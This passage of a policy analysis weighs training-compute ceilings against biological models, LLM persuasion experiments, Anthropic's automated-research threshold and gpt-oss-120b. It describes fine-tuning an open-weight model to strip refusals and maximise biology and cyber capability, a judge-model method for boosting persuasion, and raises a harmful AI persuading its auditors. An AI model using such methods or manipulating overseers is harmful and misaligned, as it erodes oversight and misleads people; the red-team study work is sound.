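Claude seems to have acquired related skills from biological data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted it better than every open protein language model in the comparison, but could not do the same with shuffled proteins. The latest Claude models also succeeded with proteins first published in August 2026, after their training data ended. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on large numbers of protein sequences, and found no sign of this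 in OpenAI's models. If Tu is right, Claude falls into the gap that Epoch AI saw in the 2023 order, because it is a general model with strong biological skills that was trained mostly on other data.

### Which ceilings would reach these models

| Ceiling on training compute (FLOP) | Effect on new biological models |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27, the estimated frontier | Allows about 2,200 times Evo 2's compute |
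| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4's level | Allows about 220 times |
| 10^25 | Allows about four times |
| 10^24 | Rules out models the size of the full Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3, but not xTrimoPGLM |
| 10^23 | Also rules out xTrimoPGLM, but not Evo 1 or the smaller Evo 2 |

A freeze at today's frontier or a cut to Grok 4's level would not constrain biological models for several years. Of the general ceilings, only one near 10^24 FLOP would affect the largest biological models, and perhaps not for long. If methods for training biological models improve threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for language models, a new model could match Evo 2 with less than 10^24 FLOP about nine months after Evo 2's release, and that much time has already passed. To stop anyone from repeating the phage work with a new model, a ceiling might have to be below 10^22 FLOP, because Evo 1 took only slightly more than that.

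People could also retrain the copies of Evo 2 they already have. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would make this illegal if the law counted a model's original training towards the total. But retraining usually takes far less compute than the original run, so inspectors who watch for large runs would probably miss it.

A freeze could indirectly affect biological design by limiting the agents that operate the design tools. If an agent would need a more capable language model than any that exists today to replace an expert at operating them, a freeze might delay such agents, even though the design tools themselves would remain far below the compute ceiling.

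## A persuasion experiment across 19 language models

Researchers have measured persuasion in models whose training compute differs by a factor of more than 60,000, whereas for hacking and biology, outsiders have to infer the compute behind a dangerous ability from release dates and a few published totals. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about politics with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Models trained with more compute were more persuasive, but later training and the instructions a model received could make a bigger difference than a tenfold increase in compute.

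### How the researchers measured persuasion

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as health care, immigration and tax, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing views. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and seven exchanges.

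A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference in average final rating, in percentage points, between people who talked with the model and the control group. An effect of nine points therefore means that average agreement was nine points higher on the scale, not that nine in a hundred people changed sides.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive when people chatted with them than when people read a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained.

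The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, close to Grok 4's total. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers gave most of the open-weight models the same post-training, using 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. The commercial models came with their developers' own post-training, which the developers do not disclose.

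### What ten times the compute buys

A straight line fitted the results as well as any curve the researchers tried:

effect in points ≈ constant + 1.59 × log10(training FLOP)

Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models with identical post-training, but only 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) among models with their developers' own post-training. The experiment therefore did not establish that more compute makes the models people use more persuasive.

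| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | about 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with persuasion training | 7.5 × 10^23, plus a second model | about 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.1 |

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the two versions of GPT-4o were trained with the same amount of compute and differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

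Now suppose a ceiling cuts training compute 500-fold. That is the distance from Grok 4 down to 10^24 FLOP, and also from the extrapolated frontier at the end of 2026 down to the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the slope held, the loss would be:

1.59 × log10(500) ≈ 1.59 × 2.7 ≈ 4.3 points

Given the uncertainty in the slope, the loss could be between 2.9 and 5.7 points. The average effect across the conditions in the later experiments was 9.4 points, so a loss of 4.3 points would be a little under half of that. With the slope for the models post-trained by their developers, the loss would be 0.9 points and might be zero.

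There are several reasons to doubt that the slope would hold. It depends heavily on open-weight models from two families, Qwen and Llama, and the Llama models were trained on several times as many tokens, so some of the apparent effect of compute could come from differences in data. The highest compute figures are estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 is based on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Frontier models of late 2026 also lie beyond the range of the data, and persuasion may level off if there is a limit to how far one conversation can move people.

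Better methods would also reduce the loss. If they become three times as efficient each year, two years of progress would have the same effect as using nine times as much compute, and models under the ceiling would regain about 1.5 of the 4.3 points.

Other research does little to reduce the uncertainty about the slope. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. That comparison used only twelve results, too few to rule out a modest advantage for larger models.

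### Training a small model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method used a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. They trained this second model on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion. At each turn, the chatting model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

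This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the judge fewer distinct options. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

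In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that people can tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the judge was a version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much training compute as Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment shows only that a small model can persuade well when a large one chooses its replies. Whether a small judge would also work is untested, so the experiment does not yet demonstrate a highly persuasive system built entirely below 10^24 FLOP.

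Changing a model's instructions takes almost no effort, and it made models more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, an improvement of 27%. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

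A ceiling on training compute would leave all these techniques available. Developers can apply them to large models too, so a small model would not necessarily catch up with the frontier, but it could recover much of the capability lost to the cut in compute.

### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive techniques worked mostly by providing more information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers used an AI system to check more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They had first compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

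Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A cut in compute could make errors more common, because among models with identical post-training the larger ones were more accurate. The resulting models might be somewhat less persuasive and also less truthful.

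### Against professional persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four further experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

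The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, almost exactly the drop expected from a 500-fold cut in training compute, based on the fitted slope.

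These newer models were no more persuasive than the best combinations in the earlier experiments. The experiments used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is rough.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI had persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation.

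A lasting shift of two points from one short chat is still notable, and people may talk to a chatbot hundreds of times. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid, and few people may sit through 15 minutes of dense political argument with a chatbot outside a survey.

### What exposed campaigns have achieved

Covert political campaigns have used chatbots for years, mostly with little success. OpenAI exposed five such campaigns in May 2024, and none scored above 2 on a six-level impact scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes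 the campaign's reach as modest and reports that OpenAI placed it at the low end of level 3.

Two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* went further. OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America at 5 and an Iranian one at 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russian operators appear to have run a research centre whose local staff did not know whom they were working for. They also circulated fake recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

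AI played a supporting part in both campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. They did use it for fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The Iranian group's AI-written social media comments drew few likes or replies.

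The high ratings reflect how far the stories spread, and nobody has shown that the stories changed many minds. DiResta (2026) likewise writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The campaigns are also poor evidence about the ability the experiments measured, since planting an article is different from arguing with someone for ten minutes. And OpenAI can only report on the operations it catches.

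### Is persuasion a catastrophic risk?

OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It now handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires a tracked danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable, but does not apply these criteria to persuasion one by one. Persuasion is measurable, so the case for dropping it presumably rests on the other criteria, since propaganda is old and opinions usually shift slowly enough for opponents to respond.

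Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) went the other way and added a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. Its concern, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), is that someone could misuse a powerfully manipulative model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company seems less sure of this threshold than of its others, since Google DeepMind (2026) calls it "exploratory". The framework's April 2026 version still lists it alongside cyberattacks and weapons, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk.

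For mass political persuasion, the evidence so far supports OpenAI's position. The effect loses most of its strength within months, and rival campaigns can produce it too, which makes it unlike a working exploit or a virus. A shift of a few points could still decide a close election, and control of the most persuasive systems could concentrate political power, but these harms would build up over many conversations, where opponents could see them.

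Google DeepMind's position is stronger where the target is one person with unusual authority. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims could persuade its auditors. It would not matter then if the effect later wore off. None of these experiments comes close to testing this scenario, because the participants were strangers with nothing at stake beyond a £1 bonus.

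### How much a ceiling could do

It makes sense to look for D, the least compute that can produce the dangerous ability, in the case of cyberattack. Persuasion has no obvious D, because the measured effect rises gradually, with no point that separates harmless models from dangerous ones. A compute ceiling could only make the most persuasive models somewhat less persuasive.

A freeze at today's frontier would do little to limit persuasion. If the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold by the end of 2027, the freeze would prevent a gain of about 1.1 points, a third of the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. A 500-fold cut in training compute would in theory achieve more, but later training and better instructions could make up much of the loss, just as later training has raised other abilities of smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B would be legal to train even under a ceiling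 of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can already download it.

Other restrictions look more promising. A messaging platform could reduce the AI's advantage at its source by limiting the length and speed of automated replies, if it could recognise automated accounts. OpenAI could refuse to let customers train its models to judge persuasion, as the researchers trained GPT-4o to do, though a determined group might use a large open-weight model instead. That group would still need thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. The UK AI Security Institute already keeps most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments private, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

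## Anthropic's models and the automation of AI research

People fear a model that can hack or persuade because someone might misuse it. A model that can do AI research adds a second worry, that it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats the company tracks develop very quickly.

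The same ability could also weaken a compute ceiling. As methods improve, a dangerous capability that now takes more compute than the ceiling allows can later be reached within it. That could happen sooner if AI systems do much of the research.

### Two ways to cross the threshold

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Under the version of July 2026, either of two conditions is enough:

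- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The "earlier rate" is a demanding standard. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

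Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of nine times as much compute. At twice that rate, one year would have the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much compute. If compute still grows only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of improvement at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3).

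Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The February version changed what Anthropic commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. For automated research, it recommends security that even top-tier states could not defeat. Anthropic itself plans to explore ways of reaching such security, log and analyse all critical AI development work, and publish risk reports that outsiders have reviewed. It promises to delay development as needed to contain the risk if it has, or is about to have, a model over this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It has also made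 commitments aimed at following the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

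METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. Models that can't replace a company's researchers might still greatly speed up its progress. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any report that the model had automated a key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the assessment drew on an earlier review for which Anthropic had shown METR passages redacted for the public and answered more than two dozen questions.

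Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into an index called AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, who had worked with older and less capable models. If that is right, progress sped up without automation, but Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its explanation.

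By June the company was cautious enough to restrict outside use. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help in building cutting-edge AI, a classifier can make it refuse or pass the request to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*

The August Risk Report still found that no model met the threshold and rated the risk as low. But Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, reports that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Claude was also writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.

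Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version was less definite. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

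In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. The two judgements are compatible because a company can advance twice as fast as before without yet having built anything catastrophic.

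Anthropic's position moved in the same direction. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and at about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. In its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

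### What Claude does inside Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's output rises when code output rises eightfold. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain in research must be smaller. Under each of the standard economic models that Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which nobody has shown. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

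People still choose the direction of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at deciding which goals to pursue. This fits the second route to the threshold better than the first. The company still needs researchers, but they may make progress much faster if they can hand over every experiment.

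### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

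METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this estimate.

| Way of measuring the acceleration | Factor |
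|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

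AI's share of the acceleration is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

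Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But the public cannot check the 80% figure, which matters most for deciding whether AI caused the acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

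The choice of baseline is another weak point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's comparison period began before the first reasoning models appeared, so its baseline mixes slow and fast progress. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was set in the first year of reasoning models, recent progress may be less than twice as fast.

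Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the trend, could explain the figures for released models alone, but not the figures that include unreleased models.

### Longer tasks and poor judgement

METR also measures time horizons, as AISI does for cyberattack, but its best-known figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time instead of 80%. This horizon used to double about every seven months, which is growth of a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the rate at about tenfold a year after METR revised its tasks in 2026, but predicts that progress will slow again once developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

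The length of the tasks a model can complete, called its time horizon, is an imperfect guide to automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They also note that forecasters make very different predictions because they disagree about whether the trend in time horizons should steepen as models improve.

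In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that required judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

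These results help explain how AI could double the pace of measured progress without being able to run a laboratory. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder, because success may take months to recognise. AECI also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on it may overstate progress in research as a whole.

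METR's studies of programmers give reason to distrust impressions. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. That result is now out of date, as METR had newer data on how AI accelerates developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The early 2025 tools were also far weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff used in the autumn of 2026.

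### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in the output of individual researchers. Her estimate has three steps:

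1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Improving methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

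Anthropic's staff say internal models speed them up about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR criticised an earlier staff survey as unreliable and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws on METR's assessment. It estimates that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

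The group also forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is similar to Anthropic's first condition.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
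| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now expect that point to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give fairly similar dates but rely on much of the same evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. The models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks are also some reason to doubt that the trend will continue at the same rate.

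OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. If Anthropic's staff really work ten times as fast with its internal models, those models probably help as much as giving each researcher an extra engineer, which is how OpenAI defines High. But doubling the pace of progress is well short of the fivefold pace that would be a sign of Critical, so a company could be over Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's upper one.

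### Would research stall under a ceiling?

Much of the case for a compute ceiling depends on whether methods can keep improving without larger training runs. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a hundred times as many ideas may gain little if it can't run more experiments. But better researchers could choose more promising experiments, run them on smaller models, and find mistakes before using any compute.

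Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both relative to today. If the two start out equally important, total research effort R is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × C), the version that Cotra uses. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. In the table, compute for experiments stays fixed and only labour increases. The three elasticities are illustrative, not measured.

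| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | Never more than 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating research would give a modest one-time boost, and then the gains would stall. With an elasticity of 1 or 2, AI labour could keep accelerating research even if the number of chips stayed fixed, though new ideas might become harder to find.

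Past growth is weak evidence about which row is right, because AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time. Anthropic's recent experience is more informative, because its effective labour has jumped but its compute growth has not. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest form of the bottleneck view, which holds that extra labour makes almost no difference unless compute growth speeds up too. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating.

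That caution seems right. If Anthropic's staff do work 12 times as fast, the formula predicts a 1.85-fold gain in research effort with an elasticity of 0.5, and a 3.5-fold gain with an elasticity of 1. Cotra's estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast falls between these figures, so it doesn't show which elasticity is right. Her tenfold figure for labour doesn't show this either, because she assumed an elasticity of 1 to calculate it.

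The two sides also disagree about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Some improvements may appear, or become useful, only above a certain scale. If much of progress depends on such improvements, a ceiling on training compute would slow research even with unlimited labour, because nobody could train models large enough for the next ones to appear. METR found no coming bottleneck, which Davidson treats as evidence against this. But METR studied a company that was free to train larger models, so its finding may not apply under a freeze.

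The effect of a compute ceiling also depends on whether it comes from a legal limit or a shortage of chips. A legal limit on the size of a single training run leaves companies free to run as many smaller experiments as they can afford, and they can use the chips that would have gone into larger runs. Some treaty proposals would restrict the research itself, partly to close this gap. A shortage of chips would limit both the experiments and the number of AI systems a company could run as researchers.

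### How quickly a freeze could wear out

The next table assumes a freeze on training compute at the extrapolated frontier of 5 × 10^27 FLOP and uses the medium-horizon figure of 4 × 10^31 FLOP for transformative AI. It compares the usual threefold yearly improvement in methods with rates two and three times as fast.

| Methods improve each year by a factor of | Transformative AI falls to the ceiling after | A danger now needing ten times the ceiling falls to it after |
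|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 9 (twice as fast) | 4.1 years | 1 year |
| 27 (three times as fast) | 2.7 years | 8 months |

If Cotra is right about how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and a freeze would not slow that improvement, the freeze would cause a delay a third to a half as long as previously estimated. Further acceleration would shorten the delay again, while a bottleneck in experiments would lengthen it.

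### Near the line at today's compute

Anthropic's models do not yet meet the first condition, replacing all of the company's researchers. They cannot choose research goals as well as people do, and even the AI Futures Project forecasts the equivalent milestone for 2027.

Public data are not enough to tell whether Anthropic has met the second condition. METR's estimate of the acceleration is close to two, but reasonable changes in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is largely secret. Anthropic is probably close to meeting the condition and may already have met it.

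Existing models already appear to make research substantially faster, which matters more for a freeze than exactly how capable they are. Under a freeze, Anthropic could still use these models and run more copies of them, and competitors could train equally capable ones. A freeze might still delay full automation if that requires a larger model than any yet trained. The effect of a lower compute limit is harder to judge, because Anthropic has not published the training compute of Opus 4.6, which METR judged incapable of automating research in any key field, or of the stronger models its staff used by October.

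## gpt-oss-120b and capability at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of some open-weight models fairly closely, so these models are better evidence than Anthropic's about a ceiling set well below the frontier. OpenAI trained one of them, gpt-oss-120b, with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, and released it in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI retrained copies of the model as a hostile group might, and the copies still fell short of OpenAI's High capability threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. That result supports a compute ceiling, provided the ceiling is low. How long it remains true depends on how fast better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute.

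### Where the compute figure comes from

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger model's training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and large runs often reach around 40% of a chip's top speed. So:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast, so the total comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives a figure of about 5 × 10^24 in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which lies between the two estimates.

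| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 times as much |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 63 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10^24 | 100 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 125 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | 670 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |

The last figure follows from OpenAI's statement that the smaller gpt-oss model needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours than the larger one.

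### An attempt to make the model dangerous

Companies used to test open-weight models mainly by checking how often they refused harmful requests. But anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared these copies mainly with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had rated below High in both fields.

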